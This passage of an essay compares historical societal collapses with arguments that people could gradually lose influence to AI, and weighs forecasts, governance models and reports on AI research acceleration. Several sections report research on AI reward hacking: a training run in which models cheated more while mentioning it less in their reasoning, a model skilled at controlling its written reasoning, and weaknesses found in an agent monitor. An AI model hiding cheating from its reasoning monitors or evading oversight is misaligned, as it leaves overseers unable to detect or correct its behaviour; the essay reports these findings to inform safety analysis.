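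In a comparison of 26 Mesoamerican settlements, those with more shared public infrastructure tended to flourish for longer. The result is suggestive, but the cause could run the other way, since a city that prospers for centuries has more time to build plazas and temples. Archaeologists also have to infer how a city was governed from the same buildings.

### Diamond's successes in Japan and Tikopia

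Diamond knew he needed successful cases, and *Collapse* describes several, including Japan, which is still mostly covered in forest. In the seventeenth century, the long peace under the Tokugawa shoguns brought a building boom that stripped many of the accessible forests. A fire in 1657 destroyed about half of the capital, Edo, and rebuilding it took still more timber. Within a decade the government was warning about erosion and ordering people to plant seedlings. Officials later made detailed inventories of trees, had guards check the roads for illegal timber, and limited the wood people could use according to their rank.

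People have lived for nearly 3,000 years on Tikopia, a Pacific island of less than five square kilometres. Without a strong central government, they replaced most of the natural forest with orchards and gardens, and in about 1600 they killed all their pigs, which damaged the gardens and ate much more food than they provided. They also limited their population, partly through abortion and infanticide.

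Diamond thinks the rulers of Japan and Tikopia had good reasons to plan ahead. The shoguns expected to pass a peaceful country on to their heirs, and a Tikopian chief lived close to everyone else's gardens. Neither elite could easily escape the damage. But Japan also saved its own resources by obtaining fish and other goods from the Ainu of Hokkaido, whose own supplies suffered.

Japan and Tikopia also had natural advantages. In 2004 the archaeologist Barry Rolett and Diamond compared deforestation on 69 Pacific islands and found that it was worse on islands that were dry, cool or small, or that received little volcanic ash and dust to renew the soil. Japan and Tikopia have plenty of rain and ash, so their trees grow back quickly. Easter Island did badly on most of these measures. By including islands that kept their forests, Rolett and Diamond avoided the selection bias that weakens explanations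 based on one famous case. Their result also means that good or bad decisions account for less of the difference in deforestation.

### Whether stories of collapse leave out the survivors

Some scholars object to how Diamond and others write about collapse. The geographer Karl Butzer, in *Collapse, Environment, and Society* (2012), examined five cases from the Old World and concluded that collapse has many causes and is rarely abrupt. He complained that too much attention to droughts and other stresses leads writers to underestimate how well people limit the damage and rebuild. In *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, specialists argue that many supposedly vanished societies reorganised and have living descendants, such as the millions of people who still speak Mayan languages. They also dispute the idea that societies "choose" to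 fail.

Diamond replied in *Nature* in 2010, arguing that it makes no sense to call a society resilient if most of its people disappear, or if it loses its writing and government for centuries. He was right that a disaster can be large even if some people survive it. But his critics did not deny that states had fallen or cities had emptied, and a book about failure can easily give readers the impression that nobody survived.

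Seshat's records contain good examples for both sides. When the state of Monte Albán broke up, 15 to 20 smaller states replaced it and the valley's population grew larger than ever. Seshat classes this as fragmentation rather than collapse, although it might well be a collapse in Tainter's sense. In the Copán Valley, in what is now Honduras, the Maya population fell from about 28,000 in the late eighth century to around 15,000 by 900. Some people may have moved elsewhere, as those who left Monte Albán did, but losing nearly half its population in little more than a century was serious for the valley, even if descendants of those people are alive today.

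## How people could gradually lose influence to AI

Rome's patricians made concessions to the plebeians partly because they needed them as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people's influence over modern institutions also depends on those institutions needing them, and that AI could end that need without anyone seizing power. Companies, governments and individuals would keep choosing AI over people because it was cheaper or better, until people had little say over their own future.

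### The argument and its weak points

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to run. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and a co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and richer economies.

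Being needed did little for the Abbasid peasants, whose taxes paid for the caliphs' wars, and even less for slaves. The plebeians were better off because they could refuse to serve, and did so together. People can also do well without being needed, as pensioners do in rich countries, which spend a great deal on them although they do little paid work. But pensioners vote, they have working relatives, and younger people expect to grow old, so their example is weak evidence of how people would fare in a country where hardly anyone works. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the argument assumes today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves. If these institutions are already failing people, people may be unable to recognise the problem or organise against it.

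The next claim is that AI can replace people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. It would not have to be better than people at everything to do this. If AI could do an accountant's daily work for a fortieth of the price, few clients would pay an accountant, however rich the economy had become. Many economists expect AI to make human work more valuable, as earlier machines often did, but Duvenaud complains that they rarely consider machines that can compete with people at everything. People may also insist on human nurses or judges. This could protect some jobs, but probably not enough for taxes on them to fund a government.

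Consent is harder to replace than labour, since an election still needs voters. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Several oil-rich monarchies seem to support this argument. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Like Norway, today's democracies would already be democratic when the new revenue arrived.

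Something similar may apply to culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay mostly critical of the paper, accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. Societies tended to fail when their ideas ruined their workers. If machines did the work, such ideas could spread much further.

In theory, competition would lead to AI replacing people. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might happen inside a government. Once AI systems help allocate resources, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so officials cut it, and people lose the chance to contest decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, adds that people working with AI could outcompete people working without it, even if the AI-assisted work reflected human values less well.

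But societies do not always have to give in to competitive pressure. Countries with far less productive economies than the United States have kept their independence, and Parliament limited the working day in 1847 although British mills had foreign rivals. Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, agrees with much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument but points out that regulation has held back nuclear power and genetic engineering. Countries could give up those technologies without great danger, but an army or an economy run by AI might give a much larger advantage, and there is no world government that could make every country do without one.

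Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losing influence in one area leads to losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs. However, the same connections between areas could keep people in control. People now own nearly all the world's wealth, which gives them political influence they can use to protect that wealth. The connections alone therefore do not explain why people would lose influence rather than keep it. Competition has to explain that, so this argument is no stronger than the claim about competition.

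The last claim is that the loss would be global and permanent, and could end in extinction because people need a lot of land and energy. People have often recovered from political defeat. The Chartists failed in 1848, but almost all British men could vote 70 years later, though the country had just needed millions of them to fight a world war. Permanence is the least certain part of the argument, and Duvenaud told Wiblin that he has no conclusive reason why people could not keep collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

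A broader objection is that even if AI does nearly all the work, the outcome depends on who owns it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that the convincing versions of the story either need AI that does not do what its owners want, or end with a few people holding all the power. Owners of AI that did what they wanted could ask it where events were leading and tell it to protect them. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, warned in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that a small elite could gradually gain control over the world's main political and economic decisions. For everyone else this might be as bad as losing control to machines, but the remedies are more familiar. Hadshar suggests checks and balances, such as ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI.

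Defenders of the argument reply that people can keep formal authority after losing real influence. An AI system that worked for a government department might serve the department's interests, with the minister in charge approving whatever it proposed. They point out that this has already happened to kings. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them.

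### Kings and landowners who lost control

Duvenaud compares humanity's position to that of English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings started with even more power but became figureheads. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in history, and his comparison leaves out much of what happened.

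English kings lost much of their power by force. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. These kings noticed the threat and fought it. Later losses were more gradual. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse to approve a bill, in 1708. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the crown's lands in return for a fixed yearly allowance from Parliament. He chose security over independence, and his successors had to ask politicians for money.

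The landowners also knew what was happening. They defended the Corn Laws for 30 years and tried to block the Reform Act, but they eventually yielded because continuing to resist had become more dangerous than giving in. A threat to create many new lords got the Reform Act through the House of Lords in 1832, and the same threat made the Lords give up their veto over most laws in 1911.

British landowners may still have misjudged how much industry would change. The historian David Cannadine, in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), dates their decline from about 1880, a century after the first big cotton mills. Until then, many had made a lot of money from industry. The Duke of Bridgewater built one of the first modern canals to carry coal from his mines, and other families collected coal royalties or rents from growing cities. In 1850, a duke would have had plenty of evidence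 that factories were no threat to his family. Then cheap American grain brought down farm rents, and new taxes and a wider electorate weakened the landowners further.

Millidge gives several reasons why people who owned most of a country's wealth still lost power. The most profitable property changed from land to factories, which landowners understood less well than industrialists did. Nobody could invest in every new business, and the people who ran the businesses knew more about them than the investors did. The old owners therefore kept only part of the gains from growth, and Millidge guesses that owners today keep less than half.

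Suppose a few families own everything in an economy that keeps doubling. With each doubling, they keep half of the new wealth their property produces. The other half goes to newcomers, who keep everything their own property produces. After ten doublings, the old families are about 58 times as rich as when they started, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100 percent to less than 6 percent.

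A tax could stop the fall. If the state took half of the newcomers' gains each time and gave them to the old families, the families' share would level off at 50 percent. With a tax of a quarter, it would level off at a third. If the families stand for humanity and the newcomers for AI systems that own property, people could stay rich and keep a large share of the economy, but they would be in much the same position as George III, because this would last only as long as the state kept collecting the tax for them.

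Readers of Millidge's essay disagree about how much the nobles kept. Some point out that the heirs of European noble families are still very rich on average. Others answer that this counts only the families that kept their titles and land, and one adds that people notice the royal families who survived and forget the French one. Duvenaud believes the English aristocracy ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Millidge thinks many descendants are no worse off than they would have been without the Industrial Revolution, since they have modern medicine and can travel easily. Neither gives figures, and both could be right, because an heir with less money can still benefit from modern medicine.

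In this comparison, people who held nearly all the property and the highest offices lost control over a few generations, even though they knew what was happening and nobody had planned it. That supports an important point made by Kulveit and colleagues. The comparison gives less support to the claim that losing control leads to ruin, because many of those who lost it remained comfortable.

But the landowners lost influence to other people. Industrialists also wanted secure property, so the laws that protected their factories protected old estates too. They sent their sons to the same schools as the landowners and married into their families. People might have fewer interests in common with AI systems, which do not need food or clean air. On the other hand, landowners never had anything like an AI that faithfully serves its owner. One reader imagines an aristocracy that owned a share of the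 country's capital and also had the same share of its industrialists and workers entirely devoted to making it richer. Such an aristocracy would probably have kept its place.

### Whether a peaceful loss would be bad

One reader of Millidge's essay thinks that people are likely to lose power to AI and that this need not be bad. Many individual aristocrats gained from industry while their class declined, and ordinary people gained far more. If AI systems deserve moral consideration, as this reader believes, their gains would count too. Another reader asks whether this view means surrendering in advance to whoever takes over.

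This view combines a moral claim about AI with a prediction that people would stay comfortable. The prediction could be right for a long time. Duvenaud himself expects that most people would at first live well in an economy they no longer controlled, with cheap goods and excellent services. He expects trouble once the machine economy has doubled many times and land or energy has become scarce. A family living on one acre would then be using resources that could support millions of artificial minds, and those in charge might come to see this as selfish. Britain's monarchs have kept their palaces partly because supporting them costs the country very little, but supporting a whole population could cost a great deal.

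The moral claim matters even more to Duvenaud's conclusion. He puts the chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, a figure that includes sudden AI takeovers. He says his estimate would be only 5 or 10 percent if he thought a future of competing and very unfamiliar beings was valuable in itself. Most of his pessimism therefore comes from what he counts as a disaster. He would prefer people to stay in control so that they can decide which future is worth having. This seems sensible, since people could still choose to share control later but might be unable to regain it once they had lost it.

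### Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route to catastrophe, which she calls accumulative. Many harms from AI, none catastrophic on its own, weaken society's resilience until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Most writers on existential risk from AI instead imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system turning on humanity.

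Suppose damage to a society is measured from 0 to 100, and that AI adds 6 points a year while people repair 5. The society could survive a 50-point shock in the first 50 years, but the same shock would ruin it after that, and people would probably blame the shock rather than the damage that had built up.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her account with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake news is so common that rational public debate has become almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

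She compares this to the boiling frog, which supposedly stays in a pan of water because the water warms so slowly, though real frogs jump out. The frog doesn't notice the danger, but her story is mostly about people who see it and cannot stop it. Citizens resist surveillance, and reformers propose a universal basic income, which fails because companies oppose the taxes it would need.

Kasirzadeh's scenario also differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe because it ends with society breaking down, which would be terrible but very hard to miss. In their scenario, the economy can keep growing while people lose control of it, so there may never be a blackout or a crash to alarm anyone.

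Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is much more closely connected. Her example is COVID-19, which quickly spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, helped by vaccines that scientists in several countries developed in record time, so the pandemic is also evidence that a connected world can repair itself. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this is a reason to monitor them, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find. This is reasonable, but she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, and without knowing them the monitors couldn't tell when to raise the alarm.

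### Conflict and backlash

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both accounts treat people as onlookers. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that they contain only positive feedback, in which each change speeds up the next. They leave out negative feedback, such as protests and new laws, which would slow AI down or change its direction.

Jedlička's view has plenty of historical support. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. Jedlička also expects AI to develop differently in the United States,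 Europe and China because their laws and institutions differ. People who depend on AI for their income or companionship might defend it against people who have lost their jobs or their freedom, and the two sides could come into open conflict.

These reactions could begin before AI is powerful enough to justify them. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by expecting a technological breakthrough. It resembles a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. But people who expect to lose control to AI might prevent that loss by restricting AI in time.

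The charge that the two accounts contain only positive feedback is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh includes riots, resistance to surveillance and temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility of revolution but expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. In both accounts, however, resistance hardly ever succeeds. When citizens in Kasirzadeh's account object to surveillance, surveillance increases. Jedlička is right that this needs an argument, since protest sometimes works. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. But after the Swing Riots, many farmers did not bring their threshing machines back for years.

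Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that protest worked because rulers and employers needed the protesters. A strike hurts an employer who has no other workers, and a government has to worry that its soldiers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If machines can do the work and the policing, people could be just as angry as the Luddites and have even less power. Duvenaud thinks mass unemployment would give people far more time to protest, which would make protest more dangerous to governments, so governments would restrict it. Nearly all of Jedlička's examples come from times when people were hard to replace. He accepts part of this argument, and warns that governments may crush revolts and that societies' past luck with new technology may not last.

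This reply is much weaker for the years before AI has replaced most people, when they can still strike and vote. In the numerical example, people repaired 5 points of damage a year however bad things became. If they repaired a fifth of the existing damage each year, the damage would level off at 30 points, and the society could always survive the shock. Jedlička expects roughly this.

Now suppose that the damage also weakens people's ability to repair it, as in a disempowerment spiral. People are half as effective at 50 points and can do nothing at 100. If AI adds 4 points a year, the damage still levels off, at about 28. If AI adds 6, the damage keeps growing and reaches 100 after a little over 50 years. For almost 20 of those years it grows by only about a point a year, and the protesters could easily believe that they were winning.

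## Which historical failures AI would repeat

Eight patterns from the historical cases could return as people hand more work and decisions to AI. A pattern is a useful warning only if the history behind it is accurate and the same cause exists today. Several of the best-known patterns fail one of these tests.

### Reasoning from earlier machines

Iceland's Norse settlers farmed its soil as if it were Norwegian clay. Their mistake is good evidence for false analogy as a cause of failure, but it explains only what the first generation or two did.

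AI could end workers' long record of adapting to new machines. For two centuries, machines have taken over particular tasks, people have moved to others, and wages have eventually risen. Horses once had a similar record. Railways put stagecoaches out of business, but the extra goods and passengers had to get to and from the stations, so cities needed more horses than before. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. By 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over most of their remaining work, it had about 3 million. Anyone who judged the horse's prospects in 1900 from 70 years of experience with steam would have been badly wrong. People can vote, strike and own shares, which horses could not, so the decline of horses does not show that workers will fare the same way.

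Even specialists have misjudged the pace of AI. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and adds that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had also expected little speed-up. Mowshowitz was less surprised because Anthropic had put the figure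 at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier.

These forecasters corrected themselves within months, which Iceland's settlers could not do. Economists and engineers also argue in public about which comparison fits, so a bad one is more likely to be challenged. The same caution applies to comparing AI with the fall of Rome.

### Getting used to it

Creeping normalcy has the weakest support of the eight patterns. Its most famous example, Easter Island, offers no direct evidence of what people noticed, and findings from modern studies fit shifting baselines between generations better than creeping normalcy.

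For now, nearly every adult remembers working without a chatbot. Public concern has also grown as AI has spread, which is the opposite of what creeping normalcy predicts. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. But people can be uneasy about AI without noticing a loss of influence. Someone who starts work in 2035 and has never seen a ministry run without AI advice may not think of relying on that advice as a loss.

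A trend can also stay hidden because the measurements are noisy, and here a faster threat is less of an advantage than it seems. In the earlier example, harvests fell by 0.5 percent a year and varied by 20 percent, so a farmer with perfect records needed 42 years to detect the decline and had lost a fifth of the harvest by then. If the decline is eight times as fast, the wait shrinks only to a quarter, because it depends on the speed of the trend to the power of two-thirds:

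42 / 8^(2/3) = 42 / 4 ≈ 11 years.

People detect a faster decline sooner, but they have lost more by then. At 4 percent a year, the loss is about 42 percent, twice that of the slower decline. More frequent measurement would offset this, since with independent monthly figures people would detect the decline in under five years, after losing about 19 percent.

There is no agreed monthly measure of how much influence people have. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* suggests several substitutes, including how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations and how long experts on preventing disasters stay in their jobs. These would be worth collecting, but they are ambiguous. For example, officials might challenge fewer recommendations because they had given up or because the recommendations had improved.

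Figures for AI's abilities are much better, but outsiders see only some of them. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and otherwise stayed steady. The acceleration is plain when the models Anthropic was using internally are included. The trend was fast enough to see, but the company's employees could see it best.

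### Who has the information

The distant managers Diamond describes didn't know what was happening on their land. The historical support for this pattern is moderate, since it is uncertain whether the Seattle timber company's executives knew about the weeds, and news of failing fields may have reached the Abbasid court and had no effect.

With AI, the managers have information that the people who might lose influence mostly lack. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if the details would help competitors move faster, publishing them could worsen the problem they describe. But the redaction leaves the public with METR's conclusions and little means of checking them.

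Secrecy can also affect how a company words its own findings. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. With uncertainty this large, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, and readers of the public version would have been too confident that the figure was below 2.

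Outside reviewers caught this, whereas no Sumerian king is known to have let outsiders check his barley accounts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the previous report for relying on a staff survey that was too small and too vague to show much about risk.

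Access can go further than it did in November. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, an idea Mowshowitz supports. A subpoena could let legislators see the evidence without revealing it to competitors, provided nobody leaked it.

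Comparing companies is also difficult. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant overall speed-up of AI research at Google and notes that people are still involved in it. AI may be helping Anthropic more, or the two companies may be measuring different things. Outsiders can't tell which while so much of the evidence is secret.

Warning signs can also disappear in training. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's analysis of a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on this written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The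 share of its cheating that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If there were 1,000 cases of cheating at the start and 1,260 at the end, the number the model mentions would fall from 888 to about 801, and the number it does not mention would rise from 112 to about 459. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would see a modest improvement, although unmentioned cheating had quadrupled. Intimidated witnesses distort crime figures in the same way in Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt's example.

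But Google found the problem because its researchers checked the solutions as well as the reasoning. They also examined a comparable run in which the written reasoning was no longer visible during training, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. Another of Cheng's observations, about an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is more worrying. The model was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test for it did not exist yet. The first farmers on Mangareva similarly had no way to test their soil, though in their case the test did not exist until modern chemistry.

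### Companies that will not stop alone

Good historical evidence supports the idea that people leave a problem alone because some of them profit from it. Mining companies in Montana and loggers in South-East Asia are clear examples, and the same mechanism applies to AI with little change.

The money at stake is growing fast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, or about fifteenfold over the two years. A company growing this fast can spend far more on lobbying each year without noticing the cost.

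Profit is only part of the explanation, because some of the people running these companies say they are worried. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of developing their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. Two months later, METR reported that Anthropic had been speeding up. Anthropic has long maintained that powerful AI is probably coming anyway and that it is better to have careful developers at the front. Each company that believes this may be sincere and even correct. But every company can think of itself as the careful one, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Herders on a shared pasture face the same problem, and in both cases a rule that binds everyone could solve it.

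Such a rule should be easier to agree on than most historical ones, since only a handful of companies can build the most advanced models. Four of them took part in the same METR exercise. But the rule would also have to cover companies in rival countries, and governments may value the technology for their armies.

People who lose influence to AI may organise sooner than Montana's residents did. In the earlier example, a loss that grew by 3 percent a year took 54 years to become worth campaigning about. If it grew by 50 percent a year, it would take four years. But many of the people who might lose influence also find AI useful, which makes it hard for them to campaign against it.

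### Owners and investors

The evidence for elite insulation is moderate, since stored wealth can delay harm to the rich, but many very unequal societies survived.

The owners of AI would at first gain from it, not just be insulated from its harms. If AI halved everyone's income from work and doubled everyone's income from property, a household that lived entirely on wages would lose half its income. A household that got a third of its income from property would break even, and one that got more would gain. Most working households get well below a third of their income from property, so a majority would lose, but those with the most influence would have little reason to complain.

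How much this matters depends on whether governments listen to the majority. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that ordinary citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the middle class and the rich had agreed on about 90 percent of these questions, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often. If that is right, the elite has less influence over policy than the first study suggested. But AI could divide the rich and the middle class more sharply than most issues did in those years.

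The owners' insulation would also end if their AI systems stopped doing what they wanted. They would then share the danger with everyone else, as rich Dutch people living below sea level do. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that AI poses a risk of extinction, so they at least say they share the danger. But the Dutch also shared a danger, and they still did not strengthen their dikes before the 1953 flood.

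The sunk-cost effect is harder to assess. Even at Mesa Verde, people who kept repairing their houses may have been making a sensible choice, and direct evidence of the effect in AI companies is scarce. But large investments certainly make late action more expensive. Ignoring interest, a data centre that costs 100 to build and 10 a year to run, and lasts five years, has to earn 30 a year to break even. If investors expect it to earn 32, a tax of 3 a year would stop them from building it. Once it is built, they will keep it open until the tax exceeds 22. That is a rational choice because the 100 is gone either way, but it means a government that waits needs a tax about seven times as high.

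AI hardware becomes outdated within several years, so companies must repeatedly decide whether to invest, unlike the owner of a stone house. Past investments can also slow the adoption of AI. Spanish officials who had bought their posts resisted efforts to abolish them, and lawyers or doctors who spent a decade training may resist replacement just as firmly. Their resistance might be selfish, but it would keep people in positions where they are needed.

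### Whether AI makes complexity affordable

Tainter's theory fits Rome reasonably well, although invasions, plague and geography explain much of what happened there. Roman administration was expensive because it employed so many people, so AI might seem to remove the problem. If software can do a tax office's work for a fraction of the price, a society could afford more organisation than any before it.

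The earlier numerical example shows both the attraction and the catch. Complexity *C* brought benefits of 100 × √*C* and cost 5 × *C*, so the best level was 100, with a surplus of 500. If AI halves the cost to 2.5 × *C*, there are now two reasonable policies:

| | Complexity | Surplus with AI | Surplus if AI becomes unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old level | 100 | 750 | 500 |
| Expand to the new best level | 400 | 1,000 | 0 |

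A government that wants the largest surplus will expand until it is four times as complex and spends twice as much on administration as before, even though each unit of complexity costs less. The extra surplus is real, but if the AI systems fail, or voters stop trusting them, the society cannot afford to have people run what it has built. A cautious policy gives up half the gain from AI but keeps the ability to manage without it.

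Competition would favour expansion, since a country with a surplus of 1,000 can outspend one with 750. In a more troubling version, people could not run the larger system however much they spent. An AI system might write millions of pages of tax rules for other AI systems to apply, and a citizen who wanted to dispute a bill would need a third system to explain it.

Tainter used scientific research as an example of falling returns, because discoveries took ever more people and money. More recently, according to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would keep progress from accelerating further, though the company redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. This suggests AI can raise returns for a time, and Tainter accepted that new technology could do this. But the evidence covers one kind of work at one company, and Google found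 no significant speed-up.

AI also creates new work. METR argues that as AI systems begin to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, developers should protect the tools for observing them as carefully as any critical security system. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Each new use of AI may need this kind of supervision. Having people do all of it would reduce the savings from using AI, while leaving it to AI would increase dependence on the technology.

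### Whether people could still respond

The historical evidence for disempowerment spirals is fairly good for some states, such as the western Roman Empire, but poor for whole populations, which often recovered and sometimes became hardier. This mechanism applies to AI more directly than any of the others. A drought weakens a government by using up its grain, whereas AI could replace the people who would notice a problem, agree on a solution and carry it out.

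*Policy myopia* gives the most detailed version of this argument. It describes three linked mechanisms in a future where AI systems help run governments. Because these systems favour whatever attracts attention, visible emergencies crowd out slow problems. The emergencies then use up the money and experts that prevention needed, so institutions lose the ability to plan ahead. Finally, the values that people built into the systems in, say, 2026 still guide them in 2050, when people think differently but no longer know how to change the systems.

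The paper's central equation describes how a government's capacity to question AI decisions, *C*, changes from one year to the next:

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − *δD*ₜ − *α* × *U*ₜ)

*D* is the share of decisions left to AI, and *U* is 1 in years when people do not use their capacity and 0 otherwise. With the standard values, *δ* = 0.08 and *α* = 0.09, a government that delegates everything and never uses its own judgment loses 17 percent of its remaining capacity each year. The paper concludes that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years with other values. It treats the result as robust because every version has a point after which the loss is irreversible.

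But the equation can produce nothing else. Every term in it reduces capacity or leaves it unchanged, so no choice of values would let a government train new experts. The paper also reports that its preferred reforms lead to a recovery, which this equation does not allow. Suppose instead that training restores a tenth of the missing capacity each year. Even with total delegation, capacity then settles at

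0.10 / (0.10 + 0.17) = 37 percent.

If the government delegates half its decisions and keeps its own skills in use, capacity settles at 71 percent. It is unclear whether 37 percent is enough, but the outcome now depends on how much training a society pays for.

Little evidence supports the standard values either. The paper cites evidence that people relying on AI become 10 to 15 percent worse at correcting it each month, then uses nearly the same numbers as yearly rates, although a loss of 10 percent a month compounds to 72 percent a year. For the decay of unused skills, it cites a psychology article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. It also credits a 1989 book with measuring the effects of prison privatisation in Britain, where the first privately run prison opened in 1992.

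Its historical test uses the US federal budget. Spending on prevention supposedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. These cannot be percentages of all federal spending, which was trillions of dollars in both years. They make sense only as shares of prevention and emergency spending combined, which would have stayed at about $175 billion. Even if the classification is sound, AI was not allocating the budget in those years, so the figures would show that emergencies can crowd out prevention without AI.

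*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* admits some of these limits, including that it tested only one country. Its practical suggestions are better than its model. It proposes separate budgets for prevention that governments could not divert in an emergency, and rules that reserve some important decisions for people, because judgment deteriorates without practice. The Netherlands has had a dedicated fund for flood protection since the early 2010s, so at least one government has protected a prevention budget for years.

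A related argument is that the decline started before AI, as schools, news media and governments became worse at helping people understand public problems. On this view, a population that reasons badly will hand over decisions sooner. In the United States, the share of adults in the lowest literacy group rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023, while the share at the upper levels stayed fairly stable. A society that starts with less capacity can lose less of it before reaching a critical threshold.

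The order of events is plausible, but literacy figures from one country do not establish it, and they are a poor guide to whether people can respond. Around 1840, about a third of English bridegrooms and half of brides could not sign their names. Yet in that period England reformed its Parliament and produced the Chartist petitions. The protesters were organised, and their rulers needed their work. AI threatens rulers' need for people's work more clearly than poor schooling does.

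For now, people's capacity to respond to AI may be growing. In 2024, the European Union passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. METR's Chris Painter has testified to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents. This supports Jedlička's view that societies react instead of just watching, but the evidence is early and comes from a period when governments and companies still need nearly everyone.

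### How AI differs from salt and drought

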